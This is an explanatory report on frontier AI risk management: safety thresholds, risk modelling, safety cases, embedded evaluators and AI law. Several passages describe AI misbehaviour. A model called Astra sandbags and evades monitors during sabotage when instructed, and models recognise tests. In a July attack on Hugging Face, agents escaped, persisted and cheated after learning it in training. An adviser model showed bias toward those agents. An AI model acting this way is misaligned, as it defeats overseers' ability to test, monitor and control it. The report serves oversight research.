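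Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be harder to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers told it to. It could also sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage on request. It had more control over its chain of thought than Sol did and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text.

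Astra did these things on instruction, and no evidence suggests that it hid its abilities in the tests that decided its level. But the results make a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe, because researchers can no longer assume they would notice a model deliberately underperforming. Astra's cybersecurity designation is unaffected, since a model can't fake breaking into a browser if experts check that the attack works. The results instead cast doubt on findings that Astra did not reach a threshold, such as the Critical level in biology.

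Models that recognise tests cause a similar problem for measures of alignment. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model's work. It can count only the metagaming that a model writes down, and Astra's better control of its chain of thought makes that count less reliable. OpenAI lists awareness of evaluation as one of the limitations of its alignment results.

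Testing a model can also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI was not monitoring the research model behind most of the attack because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that waits for a test result before applying strong safeguards has to run the test under weaker ones. For Astra, OpenAI introduced isolation and monitoring as soon as it could not rule out the higher level, which largely avoids this problem if the company suspects early enough that a model might reach that level.

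### Vague thresholds and unnamed risks

Even a perfect test would leave the meaning of the thresholds open to argument. "Many" systems, for example, could mean five or fifty. The standard for safeguards is vaguer still, since OpenAI has to "sufficiently" minimise a risk it does not quantify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, calls the standard for High models "super vague" and objects that nobody can tell how much assurance would be enough.

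OpenAI makes its thresholds more testable by choosing an indicative score for each test. For example, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, which fell short of the score that would indicate a High level of AI self-improvement. For a new biology test in which a model predicts how proteins function, OpenAI set the indicative score at 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI had consulted 14 outside experts but still called the choice of score difficult and preliminary. Nobody has shown that 0.60 separates models that could help create a new pathogen from those that could not.

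Vague thresholds have some advantages. An exact threshold can be set at the wrong level, and a company could train or configure a model to score just below it. A looser definition let OpenAI treat Astra as Critical despite Irregular's mixed results. It would also have let a less careful company conclude the opposite, and outsiders would have found it hard to prove that company wrong.

A framework also directs attention to the risks it names. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind also has one for harmful manipulation. In May, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators that covers manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026).

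The Hugging Face attack shows how much the categories can miss. OpenAI was measuring how well each agent could exploit software, but the danger also came from the agents' persistence and their ability to organise hundreds of others. A threshold for individual hacking skill does not measure either of these, or whether a model is inclined to use its skill without permission. OpenAI has since made alignment tests a condition of using its most capable models internally, which partly fills this gap. No list of thresholds can be complete, so a developer also needs a way to search for dangers that are not on it.

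### How twelve frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had based these criteria on established practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, the paper quotes the relevant passage, explains the reasoning and suggests improvements.

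Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
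| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, which matches the lesson of July 2026. None reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. On loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of protections they had. Their commitments on important decisions, including whether to pause, used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make the commitments hard to break.

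These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and another team might have scored the same passages differently. SaferAI also used a standard that its own staff had helped to write. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI began to revise its framework, so the figures for individual companies are out of date. The findings about missing elements are harder to dismiss, because Stelling and colleagues quote the text behind each judgement, so readers can check it.

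It may also be unfair to expect a young industry to match aviation, which learned much of what it knows from decades of accidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines why the older methods are hard to transfer to AI. It reviews research on five stages of risk management: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing them. It sorts the unsolved problems into three kinds: questions on which scientists do not agree, AI companies' practices that conflict with established risk management, and measures that people understand and agree on but companies do not carry out.

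The difficulties begin with planning. A safety engineer normally starts from the intended use of a product, such as an insulin pump, and lists its foreseeable misuses. A frontier model has no single intended use, and what it can do depends on the tools and software that other companies connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Most AI standards predate general-purpose models and cover systems built for one task.

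Ziosi and colleagues offer no solutions, and they warn that a short list of problems in an area may only mean that nobody understands that area well. But their categories help explain the pattern in SaferAI's scores. The median company is furthest behind the best existing practice in governance, where it could appoint a risk officer or start internal audits without any new research. It is closest in risk analysis, where even the combined best practice earns only 39 per cent. Better analysis depends partly on solving open scientific problems, including how to test a model that may detect that it is being tested.

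## Risk limits and safety cases borrowed from nuclear power and aviation

With a capability threshold, a developer knows when to add safeguards but not how much risk remains afterwards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a developer that never estimates the risk itself cannot say how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation instead first state how much risk is tolerable, then have to show that a design stays below that limit.

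The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage, meaning overheating that ruins a reactor's fuel, is about one event per reactor in 10,000 years of operation. If 400 reactors each just met that benchmark, there would be one such event every 25 years on average. Core damage does not necessarily harm the public, because the building around the reactor may contain the radioactive material.

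For large airliners, American and European regulators expect each type of catastrophic system failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on a past rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with faulty systems causing roughly a tenth of those accidents, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, which was little more than a convenient guess, and divided the rate for faulty systems equally among them to get one in a billion for each.

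AI has no agreed figure of this kind. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a developer has a system in use. The total risk under such a limit depends on how many systems there are. If five companies each release five models a year, and each model has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 22 per cent. A limit for AI would therefore need to be set per unit of use, like a limit per flight hour, or to cap the total risk from all systems.

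The limit should also be lower for worse outcomes. Clymer and colleagues recommend something like the risk matrix used in aviation, which sets five levels of severity against five levels of likelihood. This doesn't work for the most extreme outcomes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if engineers treat human extinction as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it is intolerable and nobody could release anything. British safety law avoids this problem by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the people responsible for a risk keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is workable, but almost no cost is disproportionate when the risk is extinction, so people end up arguing about how much a given precaution lowers the probability.

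### Estimating events that hardly ever happen

Engineers cannot watch a reactor for 10,000 years to check that it meets the benchmark, and they cannot test an aircraft for long enough to confirm such low failure rates either. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, they would need about 3 billion hours of flight without one, or some 340,000 years.

Instead they calculate the probability of the rare event from the probabilities of more common ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first large attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex machine. The study used two kinds of diagram.

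A fault tree starts from the event that engineers want to prevent and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if both of its pumps fail to start, and each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 attempts, the reactor loses cooling about 101 times in a million. The power supply accounts for nearly all of that risk, so adding a third pump on the same supply would barely reduce it.

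An event tree starts with a mishap and works forwards, branching at each safeguard that could work or fail. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails after one break in 100, this sequence damages the core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all such sequences and compare the total with the limit. They can do this because they have records of how often pumps and pipes fail.

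### An event tree for an agent that breaks out

The table applies the same method to a loss-of-control route in which an AI agent inside a company tries to break out of its isolated computers, gets past the monitors, reaches a system that lives depend on, and does enough damage there to kill more than 50 people. All the numbers are invented. Each estimate has a low, a middle and a high value, and the later columns show how many times a year events would reach each step.

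| Step | Estimate (low, middle, high) | Per year, low | Per year, middle | Per year, high | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents make a serious attempt to break out | 3, 10, 30 a year | 3 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Isolation fails | 3%, 10%, 30% | 0.09 | 1 | 9 | 100 |
| Monitoring does not stop the agent in time | 3%, 10%, 30% | 0.0027 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| The agent reaches a system on which lives depend | 0.3%, 1%, 3% | 0.0000081 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 10,000 |
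| More than 50 people die | 3%, 10%, 30% | 0.00000024 | 0.0001 | 0.024 | 100,000 |

The middle estimate is one catastrophe in 10,000 years, which happens to equal the benchmark for core damage. The low estimate is one in about 4 million years and the high estimate is one in 41 years, even though each step had a range of only a factor of ten, which would be rather precise for questions like these. Using only the middle estimate, a company could still announce that it had met the nuclear standard.

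The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so analysts usually have a computer draw one value from each range, multiply them together, and repeat this many thousands of times. If each range here has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent, the final range shrinks to between once in 170,000 years and once in 1,000 years, which is still a factor of about 170. But the errors may well not be independent. If the agents are cleverer than expected, they will be better at escaping, evading monitors and getting into hospitals, so the true values will lie towards the high end of several ranges at once.

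The July attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence about the upper rows, since OpenAI's agents got out and the company noticed too late, but almost none about the last two. It also shows a fault in the tree, which counts each attempt separately even though one agent's discovery in July could let hundreds of others through.

Even an event tree this uncertain can help a company choose between safeguards, long before the company can use the tree to show that it meets a limit. If better monitoring cuts the share of missed escapes from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, the total risk falls tenfold, whatever those numbers are.

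### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt at such modelling comes from SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' safety frameworks. Murray and colleagues, who include eight SaferAI researchers, built nine models of cyberattacks in 2025, each for a different kind of attacker and target. They calculate the expected damage per year as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

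To estimate the chance of success, they divide an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and multiply together the probabilities that each step succeeds if the one before it did. They first estimate all of this for attackers who hardly use AI, using case studies and reports of past attacks. Then they ask how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks in two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

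Almost everything depends on that last question, and the answers are expert guesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, each expert had to make 50 estimates with upper and lower bounds, discuss them with the others and revise them. Not all of the estimates were careful. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability. According to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), building one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills.

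For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different specialists. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which has both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. These errors compound when the quantities are multiplied, so three that are each 70 per cent too low give a product 37 times too low. The two groups' estimates of total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

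In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. No single cause explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. These findings are plausible, but in eight scenarios they rest largely on a language model's estimates of how useful language models are to criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see which ones they disagree about, which is harder with a phrase like "meaningful uplift".

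The data may not improve with time. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, warn that attacks carried out without AI are becoming hard to find, so there may soon be no baseline for measuring what AI adds, except in experiments with volunteers. They also note that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. The assumption is harder to check in more realistic models because they have more inputs, and the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

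Some researchers have responded by asking for less precise estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe one method that sorts risks into broad bands and records the assumptions behind each. Another estimates only the probability that a threat crosses a fixed limit. It includes what defenders do, but its standard form can't represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other's moves.

### What a safety case contains

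A numerical estimate can serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. Feakins and colleagues report that by 2014 three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn up in a standard type of diagram.

A safety case diagram has a claim at the top, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe". The sub-claims that together would make it true sit below it, and the evidence for each is at the bottom. An honest writer also lists the case's known gaps. The layout forces the writer to explain why a test result supports a claim. By contrast, a developer can put 200 pages of test results into a system card without saying which results would have stopped the release.

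Clymer and colleagues propose six steps for building such a case. Developers describe the whole system, including the people and software around the AI, and what they want to do with it. They name the outcomes they must prevent and justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the weights. Then they divide the system into parts. They argue first that no part could cause one of those outcomes alone, and then that the parts could not do so together. The last step matters most for dangers like the July attack, in which agents worked together.

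### Four reasons to believe a system is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds and explain them by comparing the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | Claim about the AI system | Why the diamond is safe | Effect of growing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | The robber is a baby | Destroys the argument |
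| Control | It could not do so under the restrictions in place | The robber is in jail | Weakens it, because a cleverer system may find a way out |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it will not | The robber is honest | Makes it harder to check, because a cleverer system may fake good behaviour |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | The head of a security firm vouches for it | Makes the adviser more expert, but not necessarily more honest |

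Inability, the argument that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe, is the easiest to make today, but it also stops holding soonest. To support it, testers choose harmless tasks that anyone would need to be able to do to cause the catastrophe, train the model specifically to do them, and see whether it still fails. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that tests strongly suggested AI systems were unable to escape to an unmonitored server. For cyberattacks, the inability argument held for little more than two years, until the attack on Hugging Face.

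OpenAI therefore has to rely mostly on control for Astra. In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model would cause harm if it could, and tries to show that it could not succeed. Testers have advantages over the model, because they know where the monitors are, can try again after every failure and can use AI themselves. But they have to think of every escape plan the model might. Clymer and colleagues doubt that people could do this for systems whose work they can no longer check.

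At that point a developer needs to argue that the model is trustworthy, which is harder to establish with existing methods, partly because models may recognise tests. Clymer and colleagues think a convincing argument would probably require fundamental advances, such as a reliable way to tell from a model's internals whether it believes its actions are harmless.

Before a safety argument can defer to an AI adviser, someone has to establish that the adviser is trustworthy. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias towards the agents in the July transcripts shows how an adviser can fall short. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on whether they could be used soon, give strong assurance and still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three criteria.

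### A sketch of a case

Suppose a company wants to continue a training run for 30 days with 50,000 agents, each doing one task. Its top claim is that continuing the run has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows part of an invented safety case for that claim.

| Sub-claim | Kind of argument | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot help an expert create a new pathogen | Inability | It fails the test tasks even after special training | There may be a route that the tasks do not cover |
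| Agents do not try to break out | Trustworthiness | No attempts in 3,000 tests with tempting targets | The model may have recognised the tests |
| Monitors stop an agent that tries | Control | They caught 98 of 100 staged attempts | The staged attempts resembled past ones |
| Agents that evade the monitors cannot reach the internet | Control | Testers failed to get out in four weeks | The model may find a flaw that they missed |
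| Agents acting together add no new danger | Control | A trial with 1,000 agents on shared machines | The real run has 50 times as many |

Writing the safety case down shows where it is weak. The arithmetic for Astra's tests showed that after 3,000 tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. If so, about 50 of the 50,000 agents would try to break out, and the monitors would miss one of them. The claim about escape would then depend on isolation alone, and the evidence for isolation is that people tried to defeat it for four weeks without succeeding. A sensible reviewer would ask for a longer trial or fewer agents.

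The evidence also falls far short of proving the 0.1 per cent in the top claim. Somebody still has to judge whether it is good enough, as with OpenAI's "sufficiently", but here the reviewer can at least see which row needs work.

### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the practice. In established industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. AI researchers have mostly written theirs for a model's release, so they end up arguing that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it.

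They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Equivalent evidence for AI would cover which data the developer used, how it trained the model and which designs it rejected as too risky. Feakins and colleagues would also have developers keep a log of hazards and have a named person decide whether to accept each risk that remained after precautions. Their example case accommodates these requirements by dividing the controls on each danger into development, deployment and the period after release.

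The criticism is a little unfair to Clymer and colleagues, who recommended that auditors keep checking a case after release and withdraw approval if it fails. But it fits what happened in July. The agents had learned in training that cheating works, so a test shortly before release would have come months too late. The comparison with engines also has a weakness, because a record of careful decisions is better evidence of safety when people understand the effects of those decisions. An engineer knows roughly what a thicker fan blade does when it hits a bird, but an AI developer often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behavior.

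Safety cases can also fail in the industries that invented them. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, proposed "risk cases" instead, so that people would look for dangers rather than reassurance. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a risk case to set against the developer's safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. Their rejection is a reason for caution, but the need for an opponent seems greater in AI, where the company that writes the case usually also decides whether to accept it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, worries, more fundamentally, that setting out to argue for safety is bad for people's judgement,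 and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company was already using smaller runs to collect evidence of alignment while it held back its largest one in August.

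OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes what the documentation should cover:

- Alignment training: people and automated systems check the training data, repair tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour because it has noticed a test.
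- Containment: testers keep attacking both the isolated computers and the infrastructure that hosts them, and the company keeps records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone outside the training team then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to answer it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is personally responsible for the case and is judged on it in their performance review. If a new flaw undermines the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

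These guidelines answer part of the York criticism, since they apply during development and not just at release. The dissent is an internal risk case. Giving each reviewer a veto is stronger than a majority vote, because one worried person can stop a run. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and probably owns shares in it. Auditors are to have enough access to check the argument, but they cannot stop a run. The rules that 卜 describes set no figure for tolerable risk either, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to go ahead. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them within weeks.

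### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Engineers have understood the physics of reactors for decades. They have failure records for thousands of valves like the ones in a reactor, and its design may stay much the same for 40 years. AI developers release new models every few months, and figures for an old model may not apply to a new one. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to go after forbidden targets, but much better at breaking into software. An analyst who had used Sol's figures for Astra would have overestimated the first risk and badly underestimated the second.

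Unlike a valve, a terrorist or a misaligned agent that finds one route blocked will try another, so the probabilities in an event tree change in response to the safeguards. Even a simple safety goal is hard to apply to AI. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life", but engineers must first list the possible failures, and nobody can do that for a model with no fixed purpose.

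The difference between AI and nuclear power is easy to overstate, however, because early nuclear risk estimates were also poor. Reviewers found that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. The study had correctly identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, even though its totals were unreliable.

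AI developers can accumulate test hours faster than aircraft makers. A million copies of a model could complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But the copies share the same flaws, and running more tests does not help if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

Some parts of an AI system are already suitable for numerical limits because developers can measure them repeatedly, such as how many staged attacks the monitors miss or how long a shutdown takes. Developers can't measure the probability of catastrophe this way. If a regulator demanded proof that a frontier model would cause no more than one catastrophe in a billion hours, developers could not honestly supply it, but they could produce whatever figure they wanted by adjusting a few of their guesses.

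## Independent inspection, law and limits on the pace of development

Frontier developers write their own safety thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Outsiders could change this by inspecting the work, passing laws that require it, or getting the leading developers to slow down together. Inspection is the easiest to arrange because a company can invite inspectors voluntarily, but it can also withdraw their access.

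### Inspectors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend more on the company's procedures than on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every agent.

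Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. Their October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, says that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, a gap that nobody could have discovered by questioning a finished model. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

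Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work as embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

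The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Evaluators also work with other companies, and Anthropic considers that a leak of the architecture would be damaging and that the architecture is seldom relevant to risk. It can allow access when the architecture is relevant.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help find and fix problems in training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good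 Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

The table compares the METR arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms the assessors have described most fully.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
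| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | Whether models undermine control during training, tests and internal use | The quality of selected alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Information of listed kinds, but Anthropic decides what belongs to them | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
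| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | One report, with no results about internal-only models |

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but considers Altman's promise unfulfilled.

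NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's staff conversations on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule may well deter employees from reporting something embarrassing. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

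Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumors, but it gives OpenAI some control over which employee statements Apollo can publish. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models is harder to defend. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Under these terms, Transluce could publish findings about GPT-5.6 Sol but not about the research model. It will send a complete version of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but does not answer to the public.

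### What the inspectors have found so far

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work under stricter terms. On 20 October it published a review of the company's August assessment of misalignment. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably reveal a high risk if there were one.

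This conclusion is more worrying than "low risk" suggests, because more capable models will remove the main reason for judging the risk low. METR had access to the private version, and the examples of past misbehaviour in it persuaded METR that the monitoring was weaker than a reader of the public version would suppose. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld.

A second case shows how much evidence redaction can remove. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence was missing.

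Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, since a report meant to reduce the danger of a race could otherwise accelerate it. But the public then has to trust METR's reading of documents that the public cannot see, on one of the most important questions about a frontier company.

It therefore matters who pays METR. Donations fund METR, and companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. In the long run, Anthropic wants the money for evaluators to come from government or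 from a fund with several contributors, but neither source exists yet.

### What a bank examiner has that METR lacks

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is partly apt because banks, like AI developers, know far more about their own risks than outsiders do, and their mistakes can ruin people who never did business with them.

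But a bank does not choose its examiners or set their terms. The law entitles them to see its records, and the supervisor can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice, remove its managers and, in the worst case, close it. METR, by contrast, can only write a report. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

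The complaint about staffing has some merit. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Accountants with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also concedes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need to stay on good terms with companies affected how it handled some redactions and unflattering claims.

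Inspectors can be independent even when the companies they inspect pay for the inspections. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its budget from fees on those banks. Its examiners can still report unwelcome findings because the banks have to pay whatever the examiners conclude.

Bank examiners' findings usually stay confidential, but evaluators such as METR can tell customers, investors and legislators what they think. If Anthropic stopped working with METR after a bad report, everyone would notice. This gives evaluators leverage over a company that markets itself as the careful one, but not over a developer that never invites an inspector.

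Legal powers don't guarantee that inspection works either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved supervisory findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The examiners had seen many of the problems, but their superiors had not forced the bank to fix them.

Bank examiners also have something to measure, such as how much capital a bank holds against its loans. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can help develop standards. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees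 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### Three laws compared

Laws can bind companies that would rather not cooperate. The most important ones for frontier models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out companies' duties under the AI Act, and companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code.

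| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 computing operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Large developers, defined much as in California |
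| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents | Much the same as California, with a new state office to oversee them |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
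| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to keep a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year could face a fine of $1.5 billion in Europe. In California, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every ten and a half minutes. No executive would delay a profitable model to avoid that fine alone, though several violations would cost more and a state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

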